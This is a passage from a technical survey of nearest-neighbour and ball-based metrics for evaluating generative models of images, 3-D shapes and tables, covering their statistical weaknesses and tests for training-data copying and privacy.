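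- **Mode dropping.** They removed whole clusters and filled the gaps with images from the remaining ones. All the scores responded except the Inception Score and the Mode Score, which hardly changed even when almost all the clusters were gone.
- **Small transformations.** They shifted images by up to 4 pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees. On ResNet features the scores stayed almost constant, while on pixels they treated the altered images as a different distribution.

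Xu and colleagues then scored four adversarial networks against 2,000 held-out images, using ResNet features. They describe the images as faces in the paper's text but as bedrooms in the caption.

| Images | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on generated images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 49.5% | 50.3% | 49.9% |
| WGAN-GP | 76.5% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| DCGAN | 75.9% | 89.2% | 82.5% |
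| LSGAN | 80.4% | 93.8% | 87.1% |
| WGAN | 88.0% | 96.1% | 92.0% |

All four were far from 50%. The difference between WGAN-GP and DCGAN is only about one standard error, so their order could be chance.

The paper attributes the gap between the halves to mode collapse, arguing that most real images have a generated nearest neighbour because the generators cover the centres of the real modes. But in the table, between 76% and 88% of the real images had a real nearest neighbour. The explanation fits the pixel results better, where more than half of the real images had a generated neighbour. Those results are hard to reconcile with the almost perfect separation that Lopez-Paz and Oquab found on pixels. Both studies used bedroom photographs from the same collection, but they used different face photographs and different numbers of neighbours, and neither explains the discrepancy.

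### Generated 3-D shapes

The score is now standard for generators of three-dimensional point clouds, which represent an object such as a chair by points scattered over its surface, usually 2,048 of them. In the terms used so far, each whole cloud is one observation, so the score needs a distance between clouds. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *PointFlow*, introduced the score to this field with two distances:

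- The **Chamfer distance** takes every point in each cloud, finds the nearest point in the other cloud, and adds up the squared distances.
- The **earth mover's distance** pairs each point of one cloud with a different point of the other, so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible.

Suppose one cloud has three points at 0 and one at 1, and another has one point at 0 and three at 1. Every point coincides with a point in the other cloud, so the Chamfer distance is 0. The earth mover's distance is 2, because two points have to move by 1. The survey *3D Shape Generation* (2025) calls the earth mover's distance stricter than the Chamfer distance for this reason, although it takes more computation. The survey's formula squares the distance between paired points, while the one in *PointFlow* does not, so two papers can report different distances under the name "earth mover's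 distance".

Yang and colleagues preferred 1-NN accuracy to earlier scores because those sometimes rated generated shapes above real ones. One of them, the minimum matching distance, averages the distance from each real shape to the closest generated one. A generator can do well on it with a few good shapes among many bad ones, since the bad ones are never the closest and so don't affect the average.

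The table compares their results for real shapes from the training set with the scores that *Hierarchical Flow Matching for 3D Point Cloud Generation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports for several generators. Each cell lists the Chamfer result first, then the earth mover's result.

| Shapes | Airplanes | Cars | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training shapes (2019) | 70.6 / 67.5 | 57.4 / 53.3 | 59.7 / 58.5 |
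| PointFlow | 75.7 / 70.7 | 60.7 / 62.4 | 62.8 / 60.6 |
| PVD | 73.8 / 64.8 | 54.6 / 53.8 | 56.3 / 53.3 |
| LION | 67.4 / 61.2 | 53.4 / 51.1 | 53.7 / 52.3 |
| Hierarchical Flow Matching | 66.6 / 60.8 | 53.4 / 51.0 | 53.6 / 52.0 |

Other recent papers apply the score to more kinds of shape. *FPSGen* (2026) uses it for whole scenes, and *3D Cardiac Anatomy Generation Using Mesh Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it for models of the human heart. *Structured Diffusion Bridges* (2026) uses it for shapes made of small cubes, after converting them to point clouds.

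### What the shape scores can support

The test sets contain only 405 airplanes, 662 chairs and 352 cars, so by Schilling's variance formula, chance alone gives the accuracy a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Hierarchical Flow Matching and LION differ by less than one point in every column. With the Chamfer distance, the difference on chairs is about one correct prediction in 1,324. Small samples also make faults easy to miss. A car generator that omitted a separate group containing 10% of real cars would fail a test at the 5% level only about 30% of the time.

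The top row of the table compares real shapes from the training set with real shapes from the test set. These should score about 50% if the split was random, but the airplanes scored 70.6%, more than nine standard deviations too high. The two sets must differ systematically, perhaps because similar designs ended up on the same side of the split. Because the sets differ, a generator that learned the training distribution perfectly would also miss 50%.

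Yet Hierarchical Flow Matching scores closer to 50% than the real training shapes in all six columns. The evaluation procedure may have changed between the two tables, since the early generator r-GAN scored 93.6% on airplanes in Yang and colleagues' table and 98.4% in the 2026 one, both with the Chamfer distance. Generators that make slightly too average shapes would also score closer to 50%, because tightly packed generated shapes tend to be the nearest neighbours of both real and generated shapes. Separate accuracies on real and generated shapes would help to tell these explanations apart, but the tables give only the overall score. Scoring real training shapes in the same run as the generators would show what value to aim for.

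Many tables also mark the score "lower is better", which is wrong below 50%. *Trajectory Consistency for One-Step Generation on Euler Mean Flows* (2026) lists 49.11% on chairs for a generator called DiT-3D and 52.35% for the runner-up in that column. The 49.11% is consistent with a perfect generator, but a score of 30% would indicate copying and still rank first in the column.

### How the distance changes the ranking of shapes

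*Rethinking Metrics and Diffusion Architecture for 3D Point Cloud Generation* (Bastico, Ryckelynck and colleagues, 2025) criticises how shapes are normalised before nearest-neighbour accuracy is computed. Developers usually normalise a whole category of shapes together, so individual shapes can sit slightly off centre, and a small shift can change which real shape is closest to a generated one. Bastico and colleagues centre every point cloud at the same point before measuring distances.

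They also replace the Chamfer distance with a density-aware version, which penalises a match when several points share the same nearest point in the other cloud. For the two clouds of four points above, the density-aware distance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ordinary Chamfer distance is 0. As they added more noise to real shapes, 1-NN accuracy rose steadily under all three distances, so the score does respond to noise.

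Their results for DiT-3D were very different from the published ones. On chairs, it scored 99.0% with the density-aware distance and 91.4% with the earth mover's distance, for which the table in *Trajectory Consistency* gives 50.7%. They tested a small version of the model, which may explain part of the gap.

A further experiment changed only how the 2,048 points were picked from each real shape, either evenly over the surface or at random. Each method gave a ranking of the generators, and for 1-NN accuracy the Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.14. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. With the density-aware distance, the generator LDT scored 90.3% on airplanes against evenly spaced points, the worst of the generators compared, and 54.2% against random points, the best. PVD had the best score against evenly spaced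 points, 60.6%, but scored 82.1% against random points.

Clouds with evenly spaced points have a different distribution from clouds with randomly spaced ones, and a score based on a density-sensitive distance correctly detects this. But the developer wants to know whether the shapes are right, and the spacing is a choice made when preparing the data. The Chamfer distance largely ignores spacing, but it also ignores real faults such as points bunched on one leg of a chair. A developer who uses a density-sensitive distance therefore has to prepare the real and generated clouds in the same way.

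### Raw and standardised coordinates

The same problem arises with tables, where the units affect how much each column contributes to the distance. Suppose a table lists age in years and income in dollars. Two people with the same income whose ages differ by 40 years are at distance 40, while two people of the same age whose incomes differ by $1,000 are at distance 1,000. The score then depends almost entirely on income, so a generator that gets ages badly wrong could pass.

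Dividing each column by its standard deviation fixes this. If the standard deviations are 15 years and $30,000, the distances become 2.7 and 0.03. Computing the standard deviations from the pooled sample keeps the permutation test valid. But a single generated income of a billion dollars would inflate that column's standard deviation so much that income would hardly affect the distances. Replacing the values in each column with their ranks avoids this.

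Standardising treats every column as equally important, which may not match what users care about. It helps little with images, because all the pixels already share a scale and shifting an image by a few pixels still changes most pixel values. This is the main reason developers use embeddings.

### How the embedding changes the ranking of images

The standard embedding for images comes from Inception-V3, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) checked it against human judgement in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 generators, trained on four image collections. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether single images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. The share of wrong answers measures how realistic a generator's images are.

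Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four collections, but FID with Inception embeddings often ranked them below adversarial networks. When Stein and colleagues replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of images without category labels, the disagreement with people disappeared. With a given embedding, FID and a kernel distance similar to MMD ranked the generators almost identically, so for these scores the choice of network mattered much more than the formula.

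They also mapped which parts of an image affected the Fréchet distance. With Inception, these parts were typically outside the face in photographs of faces, and were often a single object in images of bedrooms. DINOv2 usually responded to the structure of the whole image.

Xu and colleagues found that switching from ResNet to Inception or VGG made little difference. All three networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so they probably miss the same differences between images. Xu and colleagues also checked only whether a score rose as they mixed in more generated images, which is an easier test than ranking different kinds of generator correctly.

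Stein and colleagues did not test 1-NN accuracy, but it uses the same embeddings, so its rankings of generators very likely depend on the embedding network too. Their human judgements measure only realism, so they cannot show which embedding best reveals missing variety.

### Defects that a distance cannot see

A test on embeddings compares the distributions of the embeddings, not of the images. If the network assigns the same vector to a flawed image and a sound one, no statistic computed from the vectors can tell them apart, however large the sample. Xu and colleagues wanted tolerance for small shifts and rotations, but this means that a generator that puts every face a few pixels off centre would pass. The checkerboard patterns are a similar case, because Lopez-Paz and Oquab chose ResNet features to stop the tests from relying on them. Stone describes the general trade-off, which is that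 projecting data into fewer dimensions makes each one more informative but can hide a fault that lies outside them.

Keeping all the pixels does not solve the problem, because ordinary differences across thousands of pixel values can hide one small fault. Suppose a generator of colour images, 32 pixels on a side, is perfect except that the same pixel is always white. Anyone looking at a few images would notice. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the fault makes the squared distance between a real and a generated image about 0.75 larger than the squared distance between two images from the same sample. Suppose the squared distance to a nearest neighbour is about 100 and the images have an intrinsic dimension of 20, so that the number of images within a distance R grows like R²⁰. The 0.75% increase in squared distance then makes neighbours from the other sample about 8% rarer, and the 1-NN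 accuracy is about 52%. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 7,000 pooled images.

A trained classifier could learn to use the white pixel to separate the samples almost perfectly. But it may do so for every generator, which weakens its accuracy as a score. Lopez-Paz and Oquab noted that generators of different quality can all give 100% accuracy, and suggested statistics that use more information from the classifier than whether each prediction is correct.

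Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, developed a test that uses a classifier's logits instead of its accuracy. They train a network on half of the data to tell the two samples apart, then compute its logit, the log-odds it gives to one label over the other, for every point in the other half. The statistic is the average logit of one sample minus that of the other. Permuting the labels requires no retraining, because the logits stay the same. On simulated data and handwritten digits, the test was more powerful than earlier ones based on a network's accuracy, since a confident correct answer counts for more than a narrow one. The logit difference can also keep growing after the accuracy has reached 100%, so it can still rank generators that a classifier always detects.

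## Scores built from balls around real points

A developer can't tell from 1-NN accuracy whether a generator's images are unrealistic or too much alike. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues proposed a separate score for each fault, precision for the first and recall for the second, in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). They draw a ball around every point of a sample, large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in that sample, and check which points of the other sample fall inside the balls. Weiss used smaller spheres in a similar way in 1960. Naeem, Oh and colleagues added two more scores of this kind in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). Developers still report precision and recall. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), which presents a one-step image generator, gives both with k = 3.

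### The four scores

Let r(x) be the distance from a real point x to its k-th nearest other real point, and s(y) the distance from a generated point y to its k-th nearest other generated point. There are n₁ real and n₂ generated points.

- **Precision** is the share of generated points y with |y − x| ≤ r(x) for at least one real x.
- **Recall** is the share of real points x with |x − y| ≤ s(y) for at least one generated y.
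- **Density** is the number of pairs (x, y) with |y − x| ≤ r(x), divided by k·n₂.
- **Coverage** is the share of real points x with |y − x| ≤ r(x) for at least one generated y.

Precision and density measure realism, while recall and coverage measure variety. Density can exceed 1 because one generated point can lie in the balls around many real points.

In the example with eight points and k = 1, the balls around the real points 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.5 run from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 1 to 4 and 2.5 to 6.5. The generated point 3.2 lies in two of them, 5 and 6.1 lie in one each, and 8 lies in none. Precision is therefore 3/4 and density is 4/4 = 1. Only the balls around 2.5 and 4.5 contain generated points, so coverage is 1/2. The balls around the generated points contain the real points 2.5 and 4.5 but not 0 and 1, so recall is also 1/2. Most generated values are plausible, but the generator misses the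 left half of the data, which a p-value doesn't show.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed the benefit of measuring precision and recall separately on StyleGAN, which generates faces. When they restricted it to its most typical outputs, the faces were good but very similar, giving high precision and low recall. Another version produced varied faces that were nearly all distorted, giving high recall and low precision. Its FID was about the same as that of a version with far better images and somewhat less variety.

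### One outlier can hide a bad generator

Suppose the real sample in the example also contains a stray value of 20. Its nearest real neighbour is 4.5, so its ball runs from 4.5 to 35.5. A generator that produces only 10, 15, 25 and 30 then has a precision of 1, although its precision would be 0 without the stray point.

Density was meant to fix this. With k = 1 it is also 1 here, but with k = 2 it falls to 0.5 because each bad point lies in only one real ball. In a larger sample with k = 5, a point that lies only in one outlier's ball adds 0.2 instead of 1.

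Recall has the same weakness when the outliers are generated. Naeem and colleagues added up to one of StyleGAN's most distorted images for every ten of its ordinary ones. Recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage, which uses only balls around real points, rose by less than 2%.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues knew that some balls would be very large, but they expected few generated images to land in them. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, found a counterexample. They compared 50,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs with the output of a generator called Residual Flow, using k = 5. Of the real balls, 48,373 contained no generated image, while four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four balls were centred on unusual photographs, such as an almost entirely grey picture of a ship. Residual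 Flow's density was 2.47, compared with 0.65 for a much better diffusion model. Dividing by k did not prevent the high score because the balls of many outliers overlapped.

### Values when the distributions are equal

Naeem and colleagues derived the expected density and coverage for P = Q. In this case, the distances from a real point x to a generated point and to the other n₁ − 1 real points are equally likely to come in any order. The generated point is therefore among the k closest to x with probability k/n₁, so it lies in k of the n₁ balls on average. The expected density is therefore exactly 1 for any dimension, k and sample sizes.

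For coverage, the ball around x is empty only if the k points closest to x in the pooled sample are all real. The expected coverage is

1 − [(n₁ − 1)…(n₁ − k)] / [(n₁ + n₂ − 1)…(n₁ + n₂ − k)]

For large samples of equal size, this is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.5 for k = 1, 0.875 for k = 3 and 0.969 for k = 5. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 points per sample so that a perfect generator scores above 0.95. The value depends on the ratio of the two sample sizes but hardly on the sizes themselves. With k = 1 and nine generated points for every real one, a perfect generator scores 0.9 instead of 0.5. A developer can therefore raise coverage just by generating more images.

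Precision and recall have no such formula, because the balls overlap in complicated ways. A generated point lies in k balls on average, but precision is the share of points that lie in at least one. On a line with k = 1, precision is 3/4 in large samples, because a new point falls outside its left neighbour's ball half the time and outside its right neighbour's ball half the time, so it misses both a quarter of the time. In high dimensions, some points, called hubs, lie in many balls while others lie in none, which lowers precision. Naeem and colleagues got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67 for two samples from the same normal distribution in 64 dimensions. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, compared two sets of real ImageNet photographs at k = 1 and got a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.52.

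A perfect generator or a poor one can therefore have a precision of 0.6. As with 1-NN accuracy, scoring a second real sample shows what value to aim for.

The scores also vary between samples. In *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), Park and Kim found large errors in density with 10,000 points or fewer. *The FID Lottery* (2026) points out that recall has an extra source of noise, because each new generated sample changes all the balls used for recall, whereas the balls for coverage stay fixed on the real data.

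### Same support, different distribution

The support of a distribution is the region where it can produce points. Precision, recall and density essentially compare supports, and two very different distributions can have the same support.

Suppose half of the real images are cats and half are dogs, and the generator produces 90% cats and 10% dogs, with the images of each animal distributed exactly as in the real data. In large samples, precision and recall are the same as for a perfect generator. The generated dogs are sparser, but the balls around them are larger, so they cover the same share of the real dogs as a perfect generator's would. Density also stays at 1, because the extra generated images in the balls around real cats make up for the shortage in the balls around real dogs.

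Only coverage changes. With samples of equal size, 5/6 of the points near a dog are real, so the ball around a real dog contains no synthetic points with probability (5/6)⁵ = 0.40. For a cat the probability is 0.006. Coverage is therefore 0.80, compared with 0.97 when the samples match. By Schilling's formulas, the coincidence test with k = 1 needs about 270 pooled points to detect this fault with 80% power.

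Naeem and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations. They started with ten modes and gradually moved the generator's output into one of them. Recall did not change until that mode had 90% of the output, while coverage fell steadily. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had themselves written that recall "only measures the extent" of a distribution. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme case, a "generator" that returns only the two training images furthest apart. The ball around each image reaches the other, so the two balls contain all the training data. Precision is 1 and recall is about 1.

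Developers report these scores without a p-value. A permutation test could provide one, but a test based on precision or recall would still have almost no power to detect the excess of cats.

### Opposite errors in high dimensions

In *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) placed the real points on a sphere of radius 1 and the generated points on a sphere of radius ρ with the same centre. The spheres overlap only when ρ = 1, so every score should be 0 for any other ρ.

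Because distances concentrate in high dimensions, the squared distance is about 2 between two real points, 2ρ² between two generated points, and 1 + ρ² between a real and a generated point. If ρ is less than 1, then 1 + ρ² is less than 2, so every generated point lies inside nearly every ball around a real point. If ρ is greater than 1, no generated point lies in any of these balls. The two cases are reversed for real points and the balls around generated points.

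| Generated points | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the real sphere | 1 | n₁/k | 0 | 1 |
| Outside the real sphere | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These limits hold when the sample size grows much more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proved the limits for precision and recall. A generator far inside the sphere gets higher precision than one just outside it. Recall and coverage, the two scores for variety, also contradict each other.

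The effect also appears in photographs. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed changed the contrast of 10,000 real training images and compared them with 10,000 test images. Images with 40% of the normal contrast had higher precision than unaltered ones.

To fix this, they compute each score from both sets of balls and keep the smaller value. Symmetric recall is the smaller of recall and coverage. Symmetric precision is the smaller of precision and the share of generated points whose own balls contain a real point. On the two spheres, both scores are 0 whether ρ is above or below 1. But Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, built a case with two spheres in each sample where both sets of balls give misleading results at once, and the symmetric scores failed too.

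### Thirty pass-or-fail criteria

Each of these papers examined a few failures and proposed a fix. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected the known failures, added some of their own, and tested six pairs of scores on all of them. They used artificial data, usually with 1,000 points per sample, so that the right answer was known. Some criteria concern the direction a score moves. Others require it to be within 0.05 of its ideal value, usually 0 or 1.

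Precision met 11 of the 30 criteria, recall 9, density 18 and coverage 13. No score did better than density, and the paper concludes that all current scores of this kind are flawed and that none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Density, for example, rose to around 200 in high dimensions when the generated points were too tightly packed. This is the maximum for 1,000 real points and k = 5, reached when every generated point lies in every real ball.

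All the scores failed when the distributions differed greatly in one coordinate but matched in many others. They also failed to distinguish whole numbers from finely spaced decimals, which matters for tabular data.

Räisä and colleagues argue that a score that fails on simple artificial data is unlikely to work on more complex real data. They accept that some criteria may be irrelevant or badly designed, but say the scores fail so many that they would still do poorly if a few were dropped. Salvy and colleagues dispute some of the criteria. One of their own scores failed a check because it reached 0.947 when the pass mark was 0.95. Another check requires coverage to stay high while the generator produces new modes, although each real mode then gets fewer points. When they reran the benchmark, seven results changed because the random seeds differed.

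Critics also disagree about what a good score should do. Räisä and colleagues want it to stabilise once there are 1,000 points. Vashist and colleagues want it to improve as the generated sample grows. They tested this with real ImageNet photographs in place of generated ones, and they count it as a fault that recall stayed near 0.5 when they increased the number of these photographs from 10,000 to 50,000. The first requirement makes more sense for judging a generator, which does not get better when it produces more images.

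Vashist and colleagues also added visible noise to 5,000 photographs and compared the noisy versions with the originals. Precision, recall and coverage stayed at 0.99 or above. But every noisy image had its original in the comparison sample, so it lay close to the centre of a ball. The experiment shows that the scores are high for slightly damaged copies of the comparison images. It is weaker evidence about generators that were not trained on those images.

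### Repairs

**Clipping.** Salvy and colleagues change density in three ways. They cap each ball's radius at the median radius, cap each generated point's contribution at 1, and divide the result by the score that real points get against one another's balls. In the example with the stray value of 20, the median radius is 1.5, so the stray point's ball shrinks to the range from 18.5 to 21.5 and no longer contains any of the four bad points. The score is therefore 0. Residual Flow's score falls from 2.47 to 0.00.

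Salvy and colleagues' clipped coverage counts up to k generated points in each real ball, rather than checking for just one. They then rescale it so that a sample in which 30% of the images are noise scores 0.7. The best generators of CIFAR-10 images score about 0.4, which they interpret as equivalent to 40% good images and 60% bad ones. A generator whose images are all slightly wrong could also score 0.4, so this score doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of the images are bad.

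Park and Kim replace the hard edges of the balls with probabilities. All balls have the same radius, based on the average distance to the k-th neighbour, and a point's chance of belonging to the support falls steadily from 1 at a ball's centre to 0 at its edge. One outlier therefore has little influence. In Räisä and colleagues' benchmark, this version of precision moved in the right direction more often than any other score for realism, but it met only 2 of the 13 criteria on ideal values.

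**Topology.** Kim and colleagues (2023) estimate the support from topological features that are unlikely to be noise. Räisä and colleagues left this version out because one evaluation on 1,000 points in two dimensions had not finished after 30 minutes on a laptop, while the four standard scores together took less than 0.1 seconds. Salvy and colleagues found it unstable when both samples contained the same share of noise images.

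**Correcting for hubs.** GICDM rescales distances until every real point has the same average distance to its nearest real neighbours. It then rescales each generated point using only its real neighbours, and discards the point if its scale differs too much from theirs. Among bedroom images, the worst generated hub lay in 64 real balls before the correction and 4 after it. The correction raised the number of Räisä and colleagues' criteria that clipped density met from 18 to 23, and the number that clipped coverage met from 18 to 22. Plain density had also met 18, so the gain on this benchmark seems to come from the hub correction rather than from clipping. Clipping matters more when the real data contain outliers.

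Vashist and colleagues use plain distances instead of balls. They measure realism by the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and variety by the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. These averages respond to gradual damage, but they have no fixed ideal value, and the second also shrinks as the developer generates more images. In high dimensions, a generator that is too uniform can score better on realism than real data because its points are tightly packed.

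### Rankings at fixed settings

Defenders of these scores can argue that ranking generators does not require the scores to be meaningful in absolute terms. If every generator is evaluated with the same real sample, embedding, k and sample size, a bias common to all of them cancels. Räisä and colleagues accept that an imperfect score can be useful, but warn that a single failure present in the data can make it uninformative.

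In Salvy and colleagues' results, density and clipped density put the same five of 11 generators of ImageNet photographs at the top, in the same order. But among 13 generators of CIFAR-10 images, the five with the highest density all had a clipped density of 0.01 or less, so the ranking was nearly reversed. The correlation between precision and how often people mistook generated images for real ones also differed between the datasets, at 0.76 on ImageNet and −0.82 on CIFAR-10.

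Fixed settings therefore do not make a ranking reliable, because the balls around outliers raise some generators' scores much more than others'. A developer can check for this by counting the generated images in the ball around each real image. If a handful of balls hold thousands of images each, as they did for Residual Flow, the ranking needs clipped balls.

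## Distances to the training data: tests for copying and privacy

A generator that returns training images at random passes most comparisons with the training set because its output has the same averages, spread and mix of modes, apart from sampling noise. Every generated image also lies inside a ball around a real one, so precision is 1. *On Training Sample Memorization* reports on a competition with more than 11,000 submissions, in which generators that memorised more tended to get better FID values and Inception Scores. Developers who pick the generator with the best score may therefore pick the one that copies most.

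A comparison with held-out data also misses the copies, but they lie much closer to the training data than fresh real images do.

### The three-sample test

In 2020, Meehan and colleagues turned this observation into a test. It uses the training sample, n held-out points and m generated points:

1. Measure the distance from each held-out point to its nearest training point.
2. Do the same for each generated point.
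3. Compare every generated distance with every held-out distance, and count the pairs in which the generated one is larger. This count, U, is the Mann-Whitney statistic.
4. Compute Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

If generated points are typically as far from the training data as held-out points are, U is about mn/2 and Z is about zero. A Z well below zero means the generated points tend to be closer to the training data than held-out points are, which Meehan and colleagues call data-copying. A Z well above zero means they tend to be farther away, so the generator fits the data poorly.

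Suppose the training points are 0, 2, 5 and 9. The held-out points 0.9, 3.4, 6.2 and 7.3 lie 0.9, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.7 from their nearest training points, and the generated points 0.1, 2.3, 5.2 and 7.9 lie 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 1.1 away. Of the 16 pairs of a generated and a held-out distance, the generated distance is larger in one (1.1 against 0.9), so U = 1 and Z = (1 − 8)/√12 = −2.0. The normal approximation needs more than 20 points per sample, but these samples are small enough to compute p exactly. Two of the 70 ways to label four of the eight distances as generated give a U of 1 or less, so p = 2/70 = 0.029.

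A poor fit in one region can hide copying in another. If half the output consists of exact copies and the other half lies further from the training data than any held-out point, U is mn/2 and Z is zero. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells by clustering the training points, and compute Z in each cell. Their summary statistic, C_T, averages these values over the cells with enough generated points, weighting each cell by its share of the held-out points.

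C_T is an average of z-scores, so the usual cut-offs for a z-score do not apply. With 20 cells of equal weight and no copying, its standard deviation is about 0.22, so a C_T of −1 is strong evidence of copying. C_T also depends on the sample sizes. If both samples become four times as large, the same generator's Z roughly doubles. C_T values from two studies are therefore comparable only if the sample sizes and cells are similar.

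### The experiments of 2020

Meehan and colleagues began with a kernel density estimate, a generator whose copying they could control. It places a bell curve on every training point and draws new points from the sum of the curves. As the curves narrow, the output approaches exact copies of the training points. On the two-moons data, two interlocking crescents in the plane, they found that FID and an earlier version of precision and recall hardly changed as the curves narrowed below the best width. They then compared C_T with 1-NN accuracy on larger problems.

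| Data and generator | What they varied | C_T | 1-NN accuracy against training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons, kernel density estimate | Width of the curves | About 0 at the best width, far below 0 for narrower curves | Fell mildly below 50% for narrower curves |
| MNIST digits, kernel density estimate | Width of the curves | Far below 0 for narrow curves, slightly below 0 at the best width | Closest to 50% for the generators that copied most |
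| MNIST digits, variational autoencoder (a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images) | Size of the network | Below 0 for large networks, above 0 for small ones | Above 50% for every size |
| ImageNet photographs, BigGAN | How typical the images are | Well below 0 until the variety was almost at its maximum | About 50% on the training images throughout |

The two experiments with kernel density estimates provide the strongest evidence, because the amount of copying was known. Among the autoencoders, the networks that fitted held-out digits best had a C_T near zero.

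The evidence on BigGAN, an adversarial network for photographs, is weaker. Meehan and colleagues tested three kinds of image (coffee, soap bubbles and schooners) and had only 50 held-out images of each, which allowed three cells per kind with about 17 held-out images in each. The two cells they show as examples of copying had Z = −1.46 and −1.00, neither significant at the 5% level.

### Why 1-NN accuracy missed the copies

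1-NN accuracy needs samples of equal size, so for the digits Meehan and colleagues compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 of the training images. This comparison can detect a copy only if the original is among those 10,000 training images. If the generator memorised all 60,000 images in the standard MNIST training set, five out of six copies have no original in the comparison and look like new real images. The expected accuracy is then about 46%, close to the ideal 50%, although a two-sided test on the 20,000 points would reject the hypothesis that the samples match.

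The accuracy also stays above 0% when the test uses the whole training set. A generator that draws 10,000 images at random from 10,000 memorised ones draws some of them several times and misses about 37% of them. A missed training image can have another training image as its nearest neighbour, so the accuracy on the training images is about 23% if ties are broken at random. C_T avoids both problems because it searches the whole training set for each generated image's nearest neighbour.

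### A two-sided energy test

Stone (2026) detected copying with an ordinary two-sample test by rejecting for unusually small values of the statistic as well as large ones. His generator placed a bell curve on each of 256 training points drawn from the two-moons distribution. Stone argues that this generator is less artificial than it seems, because very narrow curves of this kind are optimal for the training objective of diffusion models.

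He used the energy distance to compare the generator's output with the training points. When the curves were much narrower than the crescents' width of 0.08, the p-value fell steeply because the two samples were closer than random relabelling would make them. A one-sided test would have counted this as an excellent match. The usual one-sided MMD test and FID both failed to detect the copying, although Stone notes that a two-sided MMD test would have detected it.

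The energy test, MMD and FID all failed to reject when the curves were clearly too wide. The two-sided test should also weaken if the comparison uses only part of the training set, for the same reason that 1-NN accuracy does.

### Negative scores without copying

Generated points that are too typical can also lie too close to the training data without being copies, because tightly packed points tend to be close to most real ones.

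Stein and colleagues checked this with generators of CIFAR-10 photographs. They recomputed C_T after replacing the training set with test images, which the generators could not have memorised. C_T hardly changed, so it was mostly measuring something other than memorisation, probably a loss of variety. BigGAN's negative scores may have the same explanation, because the setting that Meehan and colleagues varied makes its images more typical.

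Stein and colleagues then swapped the roles of the training and generated samples, so their modified score compares the distances from training points and from held-out points to the nearest generated point. As in Majhi and Bagchi's permutation test, the two sets of distances should be alike if the generator memorised nothing. The modified score no longer responded to a loss of variety, but it still did not correlate well with the share of memorised images.

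They therefore recommend searching for individual copies, using a distance scaled by how close the generated image is to other training images. This is laborious because a person has to tune the threshold. With this method they found that most of the CIFAR-10 generators produced exact copies, but they found no conclusive evidence of exact copying on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. For one large diffusion model, fewer than 0.5% of the ImageNet samples closely reproduced a training image's content without matching it pixel by pixel. The search could not rule out that some images were assembled from parts of several training images.

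### From average closeness to a copying rate

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, replace the average distance with a definition of a single copy. A generated point copies a training point x if it lies in a ball B around x that meets two conditions:

- The generator puts at least λ times as much probability in B as the real distribution does.
- The real distribution puts at most a probability γ in B.

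The copying rate is the share of generated points that copy some training point. It is 1 for a generator that returns random training points and 0 for a perfect generator. Good regions cannot cancel out copying in bad ones, because each generated point either is a copy or is not.

To estimate the rate, Bhattacharjee and colleagues draw a very large generated sample and, for each training point, find the largest ball around it that meets the conditions. They then draw fresh generated points and report the share that falls inside these balls. The method needs no held-out data, but it has to estimate the real probability in balls too small to contain any other training point, so it counts the training points in a larger ball and scales the result down. In two dimensions, for example, a ball with half the radius holds about a quarter of the probability.

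In their two-moons experiment, the generator was trained on 2,000 points but copied only 20 of them, with slight noise. The rest of its output was a blurred version of the real distribution, meant to hide the copies. They set λ = 20 and γ = 0.025%. For comparison, they ran the test of Meehan and colleagues with different numbers of cells and used the result from the most suspicious cell. The table shows whether each method found significant copying.

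| Share of output that is copied | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rate | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Three-sample test, 1 cell | no | no | no | no | no |
| Three-sample test, 5 or 10 cells | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Three-sample test, 20 cells | no | no | no | yes | yes |

This example favours the new method by design, and it has only two dimensions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the estimate converges for distributions that are smooth at small scales. They also prove that no method can work without some condition of this kind, because the amount of data required could be arbitrarily large. The definition also misses transformed copies. If a generator applies a colour filter to its training photographs, the results are far from the originals in pixel space and do not count as copies.

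### Distance to closest record

Hospitals and companies share synthetic tables in place of real records about people, so a row copied from the training data can expose a person. The usual check is the distance to closest record (DCR), the distance from a synthetic record to its nearest training record. According to *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), a higher DCR ideally means a lower risk of a privacy breach.

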